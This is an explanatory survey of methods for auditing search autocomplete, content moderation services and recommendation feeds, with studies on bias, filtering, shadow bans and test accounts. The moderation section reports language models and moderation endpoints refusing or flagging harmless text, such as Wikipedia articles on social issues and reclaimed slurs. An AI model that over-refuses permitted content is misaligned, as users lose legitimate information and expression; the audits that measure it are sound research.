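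Google then filters the candidates. A company vice-president, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Sets the Record Straight on Autocomplete*, said that Google tries not to complete anyone's name with offensive or disparaging terms. A Google representative told Slate (2013) that a committee met periodically to review complaints and suggest changes to the engineers. Google does not publish the details, and Pradel and colleagues could not tell how much of the filtering is automatic and how much follows individual requests.

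Outsiders also try to influence the lists. Wang, Mi and colleagues describe in *Game of Missuggestions* how promoters manipulate suggestions to advertise terms of their choice. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* that some companies pay Mechanical Turk workers to search for specific terms by hand, which pushes unflattering suggestions down.

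Suggestions can also reinforce themselves, because people click on what they see. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google over suggestions that linked her name to prostitution. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) reports that the publicity led even more people to search for those phrases and click on them.

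### Fixed stems crossed with group names

In the simplest design, the auditor writes a few template stems, such as "why are [group] so", and combines each with every group on a list. Four stems and 30 groups give 120 prefixes. A program submits them all from one location, in one language and within a short time, so that a news event cannot affect the suggestions for only some groups. Submitting each prefix twice at the same moment measures the noise floor, and repeating the whole set on other days shows whether a result lasts.

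The program stores every suggestion with its rank and records which prefixes returned nothing. People or a model then label the suggestions, for example as derogatory or not, and the auditor compares the share of each label between groups. Labelling is difficult because a suggestion is only a few words long and has no author or context. *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs* (2024) describes a newer approach, in which a language model compares suggestions in pairs.

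Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, entered combinations of question words and identity terms into Google and obtained 2,690 questions about 12 social groups. They sorted the questions by the qualities mentioned. Men, black people and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes, according to *In the press*, a summary from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. However, a comparison between groups has a sample of only 12 groups on one search engine, no matter how many questions were collected about each group.

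Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They found that the engines heavily filtered suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, but filtered those about age and gender much less. Google and DuckDuckGo filtered heavily, while Yahoo filtered far less. Slides by Leidinger show the most permissive engine completing "Why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich".

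Google's filter did not simply protect the most vulnerable groups. Leidinger said in an interview (Hendrix and Rand, 2023, *Choosing Our Words Carefully*) that "why are Americans so" produced only "friendly", and that the same question about Italians or the British seemed to produce nothing. Women and men still attracted many negative suggestions. Of the three groups that had fared worst in 2013, black people and gay people were now in heavily filtered categories, but men were not.

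The choice of stem limits what such results can show. "Why are [group] so" invites complaints, so the suggestions show which hostile questions get through the filter, not what people usually want to know about the group. A stem such as "famous [group]" would probably produce more flattering suggestions.

### Each suggestion as the next query

A single prefix returns at most about ten suggestions, but people often rephrase a search several times and see a new list each time. In 2019, Robertson, Jiang, Lazer and Wilson published recursive algorithm interrogation, a method for collecting these further lists, and released *suggests*, an open-source tool for running it. The tool submits a root query, then submits each suggestion as a new query, until it reaches a chosen depth or no more suggestions come back. The results form a network in which each query links to the suggestions it produced.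 According to Haak and Schaer's summary of the 2019 findings, Google produced more suggestions than Bing, and more varied ones.

Suppose an auditor collects the suggestions for two politicians, Anna and Karl, then enters each suggestion as a new query and records the suggestions it returns. Every suggestion in the table except "income tax form" contains the politician's name.

| Politician | Suggestion for the name alone | Suggestions one level down |
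|---|---|---|
| Anna | husband | husband age |
| Anna | age | husband age |
| Anna | tax | tax plan, tax vote, tax speech, income tax form |
| Karl | tax | tax plan |
| Karl | budget | none |
| Karl | wife | wife name, wife job, wife age |

For Anna, the four queries return 3 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 9 suggestions. The auditor removes "income tax form", which has nothing to do with Anna, and counts "husband age" only once, although two links lead to it. That leaves seven suggestions, four of them political. Karl also has seven, but only three are political.

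An auditor who looked only at the suggestions for the bare names would report that one third of Anna's and two thirds of Karl's are political. In the full network, the shares are 57% for Anna and 43% for Karl, so the gap reverses even though the engine is the same. The two calculations measure different quantities. The first describes what people see after typing a name, while the second gives equal weight to every suggestion they could reach, including those that hardly anyone does.

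Haak and Schaer widened the search further by adding each letter from a to z to the root query, which gives up to 26 × 10 + 10 = 270 suggestions in the first level. They followed these for eight levels and collected 21,407 suggestions for 55 names. The total would have been about 3 billion for each name if every query had returned ten new suggestions, but the lists soon ran out.

### What the studies of politicians found

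Between February and June 2017, Bonart and colleagues sent the names of 629 members of the German parliament to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day. An algorithm grouped the suggested words by meaning into three clusters: politics and economics, personal matters, and places. The share of personal suggestions was 2.4 percentage points lower for men than for women of the same age, party and home state. The share of political suggestions did not detectably differ between men and women. Gender, age, party and state together explained only about 6% of the variation in personal suggestions.

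This analysis gave a suggestion that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared every day. Haak and Schaer (2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, extended the data to 34 months and weighted each suggestion by its frequency and rank:

score = Σ (2^Pᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), summed over the ranks i = 1 to 10

Here Pᵢ is the share of suggestions at rank i that belong to a given topic. The divisor is 1 at the top of the list and about 3.5 at rank ten, so suggestions near the top count most. If every suggestion were political, the score would be about 4.5. The average political score was 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women, and political suggestions appeared about one rank lower for women.

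In their 2022 study, Haak and Schaer found the opposite, a larger share of political suggestions for women. They ran the recursive design on Google over two days in February 2022, using the names of ministers, state premiers and party leaders. They think the deeper suggestions explain the reversal, as in the example of Anna and Karl. But the names also differed, since the earlier data mostly covered less prominent politicians. The gender comparison also did not account for office, and current ministers of both sexes received more political suggestions.

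The reversal is also statistically weak. Its p-value is 0.045, and Haak and Schaer report at least 16 tests, with a smallest p-value of 0.015. No finding would remain significant after either a Bonferroni or a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The 2021 result covers far more names and describes the lists people see first, so it is the better evidence, though only about those lists.

Pradel and colleagues collected 46.64 million suggestions for 793 European politicians from January 2019 to December 2020. Most of these are repeats. In Bonart and colleagues' data, successive lists of Google suggestions for the same name had an average similarity of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after a year the similarity to the first list was still about 0.45. For a claim about gender, the sample is the 793 politicians, 226 of them women.

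The suggestions changed more over time for female politicians than for male ones, and more in a politician's own country than abroad. Pradel and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater public interest, because they treat suggestions as a record of what people search for. Bonart and colleagues had looked for bias in the same kind of data.

### Users' searches or the company's choices

Baker and Potts themselves raised the main objection to calling a search engine biased. In a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, they wrote that the questions clearly appeared because other people had typed them relatively often. On this view, an offensive suggestion reflects what users type, and the algorithm only repeats it.

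Google has used a similar defence in court, arguing that it had no control over suggestions generated from user behaviour. According to Kayser-Bril, judges in most of these cases noted that the company could remove pornographic suggestions at will, and found it liable. That is a good reason to hold Google responsible, but it doesn't show where a suggestion came from. Three kinds of comparison can help identify the source.

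Comparing suggestion lists from before and after a filter change gives the clearest evidence of filtering. In December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that Google completed "are jews" with "evil". Google removed the suggestion within about a day but left some of the others she had criticised, according to Santa Clara University. The article probably led more people to type the phrase, so a fall in searches is unlikely to explain the removal. A systematic comparison requires lists from before the change, so auditors usually have to collect them before anyone has complained.

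Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, reran queries that had once produced offensive results. Google filtered more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. This difference may arise because people ask different questions in different languages, but we would also expect it if Google had put most of its effort into English.

Comparisons between engines are easier to make, but their results are harder to interpret. Yahoo's permissiveness suggests that filtering partly explains Google's cleaner lists, but the two engines also have different users. Bonart and colleagues found that only 85 of 10,357 unique suggestions appeared on all three engines they studied. Language must account for some of the low overlap, since they used English settings for DuckDuckGo and German settings for the other two. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024)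 covers two engines with different users, languages and legal environments.

Search suggestions can differ even between two services of the same company. The Outline found racist suggestions on YouTube that it could not fully reproduce on Google Search. The difference could come from a weaker filter on YouTube or a different set of past searches.

The most direct way to test whether popularity explains a list of suggestions is to compare it with query volumes. If people type one ending 900 times a day and another 200 times, and the engine shows only the second, popularity alone cannot explain the list. If the order of the list matches the volumes, user behaviour may be enough to explain it. But outsiders rarely have the counts. Google Trends gives only relative figures, scaled to the highest value in each request, and Pradel and colleagues rejected it because they could not combine requests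 for many politicians and countries. It is more useful for comparing a few common phrases within one request.

All three comparisons detect removal better than promotion. If an engine shows a phrase slightly too high, users will click on it more, and those clicks will raise the phrase's true popularity. Auditors would need the company's logs or an experiment on live users to separate the initial boost in ranking from the later demand.

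### What an empty list can mean

Successful filtering often leaves no suggestions to label, so an auditor who discards empty lists loses much of the evidence of filtering. Kayser-Bril's experiment for the research group AlgorithmWatch used 33 phrases about seven individuals and five groups, in three languages. Of 1,117 queries to four search engines, 355 (32%) returned no suggestions.

An engine may return nothing because the company blocks the phrase, because too few people have searched for it, or because the response arrives too late. Kayser-Bril suspected that late responses were the reason for Bing, which was very slow. Among the 762 queries that returned a list, Bing produced more slanderous suggestions than Google, although it seemed to produce relatively few overall.

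An auditor can tell these causes apart fairly well. Repeating the query with a longer wait checks whether the response was just slow. A neutral stem for the same group, such as "italians in", then shows whether the engine completes phrases about that group at all. If it does, and "why are italians so" stays empty for weeks while the same question about women returns a full list, filtering is the most likely explanation. A lack of searches could still explain an empty list for a small or obscure group, but probably not for the British.

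Empty and shortened lists also distort averages. If a filter removes everything except "friendly", the group's sentiment score will be perfect. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, collected about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 social groups from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Google had disabled completion for groups that were frequent targets, and most of the offensive entries came from Yahoo. The collection contains 713 stereotypes about professions and 36 about religions. These counts depend partly on how many groups of each kind the study included and partly on what the engines had already removed, so they are a poor guide to how common each prejudice is.

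### Suggestions in social apps and from language models

*Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) points out that most earlier audits concerned general search engines. The study tested YouTube with queries about four racial groups and found both old stereotypes and suggestions that expressed resistance to them.

TikTok also suggests searches to people who have typed nothing, by placing a phrase on a video or above its comments. The company tells creators that AI generates these phrases from several factors, including the comments and what other people search for after watching. Because there is no prefix to type, auditors can't use templates or recursive queries and have to sample videos instead.

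In *TikTok Search Recommendations*, Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues (2025) studied the search suggestions on videos by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers. Over three consecutive days, they collected 92 suggestions from below the videos and 167 from the comment sections of 110 videos. Two videos by NikkieTutorials, a trans woman, carried the suggestion "Nikki as a boy". On one day, 18 of the 23 suggestions on another influencer's videos were about personal relationships, although the videos did not mention a partner.

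Annabell and colleagues suspect that speculation in the comments was the source. They could not check this at scale because TikTok's research interface leaves out the suggestions and gives only partial access to comments and searches. An incident during the 2024 Super Bowl is better evidence that comments affect suggestions. Users posted remarks about two Palestinian journalists, Bisan Owda and Motaz Azaiza, under unrelated entertainment videos, and TikTok began to suggest "Bisan and Motaz NFL". An auditor could test the effect by uploading similar videos and posting the same comments under a random half of them.

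In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness set up seven British TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, on factory-reset phones with no search history (Nicolaci da Costa, *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*). Three of the accounts received sexualised suggestions on the first use of the search bar, even though restricted mode was on (Newser, *TikTok Search Prompts Expose Teens to Adult Content*, 2025). TikTok said it acted as soon as it knew of the problem (BBC, *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*). An undated test in People vs Big Tech's *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children* found suggestions that promoted self-harm and eating disorders on new accounts with the same stated age.

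Seven accounts are enough to show that the safeguards failed, since the complaint is that a 13-year-old should never see such suggestions, but they are too few to estimate how many teenagers do. The suggestions may well reflect what other users search for, but a filter meant for children should still block them.

Participants in Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) often asked for ways to block or mute particular words. If search engines offered this, a query sent without an account would no longer show what users who had blocked or muted words see.

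Language models weaken the objection that suggestions merely reflect what users search for, because a model can write a completion that nobody has typed. Its training text still comes largely from people, but the company can no longer defend a completion by citing a count of past searches. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, applied the template design to seven models and more than 170 social groups. They measured toxicity, sentiment, regard for the group and how often a model refused to answer, which is equivalent to a search engine returning no suggestions. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced stereotyping. The remaining toxic answers were particularly about ethnic groups and sexual orientations, two of the categories that search engines had filtered most heavily a year earlier. Developers have since replaced those models several times,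 so the scores are out of date, but auditors can run the same template on the newer models.

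## Submitted test content: audits of moderation systems

An auditor can observe moderation at three points. Sending labelled texts to a moderation service shows how the software scores them, but not what a platform does with the scores. Posting items on a live platform shows its final decision, which may involve human reviewers as well as software. Checking whether other users can still find an account or post can uncover restrictions that the platform never announced.

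### Error rates by group

In a labelled-text audit, people have already decided which texts are hateful, and the auditor compares their labels with the service's decisions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the service flags. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it misses. An auditor who calculates both rates for each group can find differences that don't show up in overall accuracy.

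| | Texts about group A | Texts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 5 | 25 |
| Hateful texts | 100 | 100 |
| Hateful texts missed | 25 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 5% |

The service makes 30 mistakes about each group, but it removes five times as many harmless posts about group B as about group A, and leaves up five times as much abuse of group A as of group B.

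Test sets are often half hateful, whereas most posts on a real platform are harmless. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts about each group, 95% of them harmless. If the service's error rates for each group were the same as in the test, it would wrongly flag 475 posts about group A and 2,375 about group B, and its accuracy would be 94% for A but only 76% for B. Because accuracy depends on the mix of posts, accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to accuracy on a real platform. The share of harmless posts wrongly flagged and the share of hateful posts missed are more useful, provided that the test texts resemble real posts.

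### Five commercial services

Many websites rent their moderation software. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries based on four public datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, focus on implicit hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations without slurs.

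All five services missed a lot of implicit hate and tended to flag harmless texts that mentioned certain groups, but the balance between the two errors varied widely. On ToxiGen, Google and Perspective had almost the same accuracy, 62.7% and 61.6%. Google flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones, while Perspective flagged only 1.2% and missed 75.4%. Google did especially badly on texts about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

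Part of the difference between services comes from the threshold. Each service returns a score, and the customer decides how high it must be before a post counts as hateful, so an error rate always applies to a particular threshold. If we pick one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen text at random, Perspective gives the hateful one the higher score about 83% of the time, compared with 65% for Google. Perspective's accuracy therefore understates how well it distinguished the texts. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but also flagged more harmless texts.

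The choice of dataset matters just as much. On Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, Perspective ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 97% of the time, in line with Jigsaw's figures. On the other three datasets, it did so only 70% to 83% of the time. A customer who relied on Jigsaw's evaluation would have expected far better results on implicit hate than the service delivered.

Some of the apparent errors were errors in the labels. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 supposedly misjudged texts. They considered 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses to be harmless. OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen also needs caution, because its error rates on that balanced dataset imply about 81%.

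Hartmann and colleagues ran the main tests twice, a few months apart, with consistent results. Researchers can repeat the Perspective tests only until the service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Changing only the group name

Error rates can differ between groups because the texts differ. If the texts about one group contain more sarcasm or slurs, a service will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores the group's name. A minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the name of the group, avoids this problem.

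Hartmann and colleagues made almost 35,000 minimal pairs by replacing terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the equivalent terms for white people. For Google, the pairs did not show the strong bias against Muslims that the researchers had expected from its error rates. The researchers suspect that other words in the texts about Muslims, such as "Islam", had caused the false positives. A minimal pair measures only the effect of the word that changes, so it can miss bias triggered by related words.

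*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used suite of 29 functional tests for hate speech detection. Each test covers one type of content, such as hate expressed through profanity or hate speech quoted by someone who objects to it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. It left out reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

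In 2021 HateCheck showed that classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, checked whether language models still have this weakness. In September 2026 they gave four models from Chinese developers 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group they calculated

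excess error = average over all templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95%. Yet the model Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements when they were about women, or 9.2%. The other groups averaged only about 0.9%, which gives an excess of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's excess for women was 4.4 points. The other two models had much smaller gaps.

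The models also had to explain their decisions. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates it missed. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but they suggest hypotheses an auditor can test. Wang and Song added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, apparently because the definition does not mention immigration status.

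The false positives had a different cause. The model GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points. Flagging reclaimed slurs is a problem for the people who use them, but it doesn't show that the model reacts to the word "Black".

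HateCheck's definition of hate speech also affects the results. All four models gave a different label from HateCheck's in 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without legal protection, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such sentences as not hateful, but many platforms would want to remove them.

Minimal pairs are harder to make for dialects, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can change its grammar, spelling and vocabulary at once. Auditors can instead compare separate collections of posts in each dialect, but these may also differ in subject. In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed that hate speech classifiers could penalise African American English. Using language models to label the training data has not solved the problem. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers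 on such labels for seven datasets and still found more false positives for tweets in African American English than for those in Standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the language models more likely to label these tweets as hateful or abusive. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that cues to the speaker's linguistic identity could change a model's decision, but that larger models were more robust.

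### Language models as moderators

A platform's choice of moderation system can matter more than the wording of a post. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including dedicated moderation services and general language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation endpoint.

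These scores are not directly comparable, because the same score can mean different things on different services. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the outputs that Mistral's endpoint flags a text above a score of about 0.63, and OpenAI's above about 0.40. But some differences are too large for scaling to explain. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03. Mistral's system apparently treats the group's name as a strong sign of hate, whereas OpenAI's relies more on the rest of the sentence.

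The 7,668 hateful sentences about each group recombine a few dozen insults with a fixed set of endings, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. The sentences are excellent for comparing groups or systems on identical wording, but they represent the variety of real hate speech poorly. As with several hundred videos from one feed, more sentences from the same templates add little new information.

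*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on language models, four general and four built for moderation, on 300 online posts that each contained one of three slurs. Perspective served as a baseline. At least five members of the targeted community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and these judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for nearly every system. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

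Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderation system usually lacks this information, and the models' task description does not appear to include it. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request, but its developers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts. Several of the general models were also old by late 2026. The low agreement is still a serious warning for platforms that give a model only the text of a post.

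An auditor does not need human labels when testing with texts that almost nobody would want to block. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) submitted Wikipedia text on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. The systems flagged or refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of it. Rerunning the tests automatically also revealed changes that the companies had not announced, such as a sharp rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text in August 2025. For the chat models, however, the audit measures what a model will write, not whether a platform would remove a user's post on the same subject.

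### Posting on a live platform

After foreign actors bought advertisements to influence the 2016 US election, Facebook and Google began requiring advertisers to confirm their identity before running election ads. In 2018 the press reported that Facebook had mistakenly blocked ordinary ads under these rules, including one for Bush's Beans, a brand that shares its name with two presidents.

Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, measured how often such mistakes happened. They modelled their test ads on the reported cases, to get realistic ads that the rules allowed but that a reviewer might confuse with election ads. Their software took candidates' names from public election data and searched a shop's catalogue for music albums by artists with the same surnames. It also generated ads for real national parks and Veterans Day parades in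 the relevant voting districts. The park ads urged people to visit before climate change destroyed the park, and the parade ads asked people to respect the military, so reviewers could mistake the ads for left-wing and right-wing campaign messages respectively.

The usual sample-size formula covers a single comparison between two groups. This audit varied the platform, the type of ad, its apparent political leaning, the election it targeted and the tester's location. Matias and colleagues therefore chose the sample size by simulation:

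1. They assumed how often a platform would publish each kind of ad. They expected nearly all ads to appear and wanted to detect differences of at least 5 percentage points.
2. For each possible sample size, the software simulated thousands of audits under these assumptions, including the data collection.
3. It calculated the estimates and error bars that each simulated audit would produce, which showed whether the sample could reveal a difference of that size.

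The researchers settled on about 20 ads for each combination of factors, or 240 for each main analysis, and registered the analysis code before collecting any data. In September and October 2018, seven testers submitted 477 ads. All seven testers were US citizens, but some posted from abroad and paid in foreign currency.

Google blocked none of the 239 ads submitted to it, and Facebook blocked 10 of 238 (4.2%). Most of Facebook's mistakes were in ads about parks (7 of 40) and parades (2 of 41), and it blocked only one of the 157 album ads. The researchers appealed two of the decisions and Facebook reversed both, which supports their view that the ads complied with the rules.

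Google blocked none of these ads, a result that is harder to interpret. A company that enforces its rules accurately would block none of them, but neither would one that does not enforce its rules at all. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to submit real election ads, which they decided against for legal and ethical reasons. They also found no statistically significant political bias at Facebook, but ten blocked ads are too few to rule it out. Comparing park ads with parade ads could not have settled the question either. All the park ads were meant to look left-wing and all the parade ads right-wing, so the effect of political leaning could not be separated from the effect of topic.

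Posting test content affects people who have not agreed to take part. Matias and colleagues kept the exposure small by limiting each ad to 48 hours and a budget of one dollar or pound a day. They had planned for testers to register as political advertisers, but dropped the idea because the platforms would have published the testers' names. They also considered that a company might blame the employees who review ads for errors its own policies caused. Their university's ethics board decided the audit was outside its remit, so the researchers had to weigh these risks themselves.

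Test posts containing hate speech would be much harder to justify, since they could hurt anyone who saw them before the platform removed them. Fasching and Lelkes never published their hateful sentences, and consulted researchers from the affected communities when designing the study. An auditor of a live platform can instead report hateful posts that are already online and record the response, but this tests how the platform handles complaints rather than how well it detects hate by itself. Live tests are therefore better suited to measuring wrongful removal than what a platform misses.

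### Could random bugs explain Twitter's shadow bans?

A shadow ban makes a user or their posts harder for others to find, without the user's knowledge. Twitter denied using shadow bans, and in July 2018 it attributed some visibility problems to bugs it had fixed. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested whether random bugs could produce the pattern of restrictions they observed.

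Their program checked whether Twitter suggested each account to people typing in the search box, whether the account appeared in the results for its exact name, and whether Twitter replaced its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. An account that failed any of these checks counted as restricted. The checks provide direct evidence of reduced visibility but cannot detect milder measures, such as a lower position in other people's feeds.

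In April 2020 Le Merrer and colleagues collected over 2.5 million Twitter profiles. They started from randomly chosen accounts, celebrities, suspected bots and French members of parliament, and followed replies and retweets to reach the accounts around them. The average share of restricted accounts was 2.34% around the random accounts and 0.50% around the members of parliament.

For the main test, the researchers assumed that a bug would affect every account independently with the same probability, which they set at the 2.34% found around the random accounts. The number of restricted accounts in a neighbourhood should then follow a binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in repeated rolls of a die. In one neighbourhood of 703 accounts, this model predicts about 16 restricted accounts, with a standard deviation of about 4. About 319 (45.4%) were actually restricted. The probability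 of such a result under the model is around 10⁻³¹⁵. This was the most extreme of 947 neighbourhoods, but the result would still be extremely improbable under the model after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Restrictions also clustered among direct contacts. An account that had interacted with a restricted account was itself restricted in 9.3% of cases, about four times the average. Le Merrer and colleagues fitted a simple contagion model, in which 1.5% of accounts start out restricted and each passes the restriction to each of its contacts with a probability of nearly 10%. This model matched the data much better than the random model. It describes the clustering but does not mean that restrictions actually spread from one user to the next.

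The test rules out a fault that affects accounts evenly and independently, but many bugs do not work that way. A spam filter that misclassified one community's slang or habits as spam would also create clusters, and Twitter could fairly call that a bug. The restrictions therefore probably depended on something that connected users had in common, but the clustering cannot show whether Twitter intended them. Nearly all accounts whose tweets were hidden also failed the two milder checks, while most accounts with the mildest restriction did not have their tweets hidden. This pattern is more suggestive of a policy, because penalties that increase in steps would produce it, but a single faulty score with several thresholds could too.

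### What a database of removals leaves out

Under the DSA, platforms in the EU must give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove content, restrict its reach or suspend an account, as *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains. The European Commission has collected these statements in the public DSA Transparency Database since September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024), whereas the database records individual decisions and platforms must update it continually.

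Researchers can use the DSA Transparency Database to compare how often platforms remove content and what reasons they give, but the platforms report these actions themselves (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023). A shadow ban that a platform fails to report would be missing from the database, so outside tests of visibility are still a useful check.

Researchers also cannot calculate an error rate from the database, because it contains only the posts that platforms acted on. Matias and colleagues described the same problem with the companies' archives of political ads, which left out every ad the companies had not labelled as political. Platforms must publish the error rate of their automated moderation every six months, but they calculate that figure themselves.

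Suppose a platform hosts a million posts and removes 10,000 of them, and an auditor who can read all the removed posts finds that 9,000 were harmful and 1,000 were harmless. One removal in ten was a mistake, but the auditor can't calculate the false positive rate or the false negative rate from the removals alone, because both depend on how many of the 990,000 posts that stayed up were harmful.

Suppose the auditor draws a random sample of 2,000 of the posts that stayed up and finds 20 harmful ones, or 1%. That implies about 9,900 harmful posts among all those that stayed up. Adding the 9,000 that the platform correctly removed gives a total of about 18,900 harmful posts, so the false negative rate is 9,900/18,900, or 52%. The false positive rate is 1,000 out of roughly 981,100 harmless posts, or 0.1%. With only 20 harmful posts in the sample, the false negative rate could plausibly be between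 about 42% and 63%. To compare groups, the auditor would need such a sample from each group.

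## Controlled test accounts: audits of feeds and recommendations

Users see only a small part of what moderation leaves up, because a recommender selects the items for each person's feed. Auditors can study that selection with test accounts.

### The steps of a test-account study

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons get rid of recommendations that a user doesn't want. Their study shows the usual steps:

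1. Create accounts. Each account got one of four topics, such as the political right or criticism of religion.
2. Build a history. The account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each.
3. Act by a fixed rule. It then repeated a single strategy, such as clicking "Not interested" on the first recommended video from a channel on its topic's list.
4. Record the feed. Software tracked how the recommendations changed throughout.
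5. Compare with a control. The control accounts built the same kind of history and then only refreshed the homepage.

Without the control, the researchers would have mistaken any decline that happened by itself for an effect of a button. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No strategy significantly reduced the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

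An auditor can write the test inputs for a moderation classifier in advance, but not those for a feed, because they depend on what the feed recommends during the test. If an account can respond to each post in four ways, 50 posts allow 4⁵⁰ different histories, or about 10³⁰, even if the posts are always the same. An auditor can only choose a rule for responding and observe what the feed recommends.

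Small differences between accounts can also grow. Suppose a feed starts with 10% political videos, and each political video an account watches raises that share by one percentage point. Two identical accounts watch ten videos each, and by chance one gets three political videos and the other gets none. Their feeds are now 13% and 10% political, so the gap will probably widen over the next ten videos.

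### Same behaviour, different profile

Giving accounts different rules for responding to posts can also distort a comparison. Suppose a platform ignores age but shows more toxic posts to anyone who opens the replies to them. An auditor sets up one account as a 25-year-old who opens those replies and another as a 60-year-old who skips toxic posts. After a week, toxic posts make up 12% of the younger account's feed and 8% of the older one's. The gap comes from the different responses, but the auditor could mistake it for an effect of age. If both accounts had opened the replies, both feeds would contain 12%.

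Morosini, Cen and colleagues designed an audit of X to avoid this problem, which they describe in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Their estimand is

E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed. The signals s₁ and s₀ are two versions of what the platform can see of the user, such as birth dates that make the user 25 or 60. The policy π is the account's rule for responding to each post, and E is the average over all the histories that could result. Because π is the same in both terms, only the platform's response to the signal can make the terms differ. In the example above, the estimand is zero, but an auditor who compares E[Y | s₁, π₁] with E[Y | s₀, π₀], where the behaviour changes along with the age, gets a difference of 4 percentage points.

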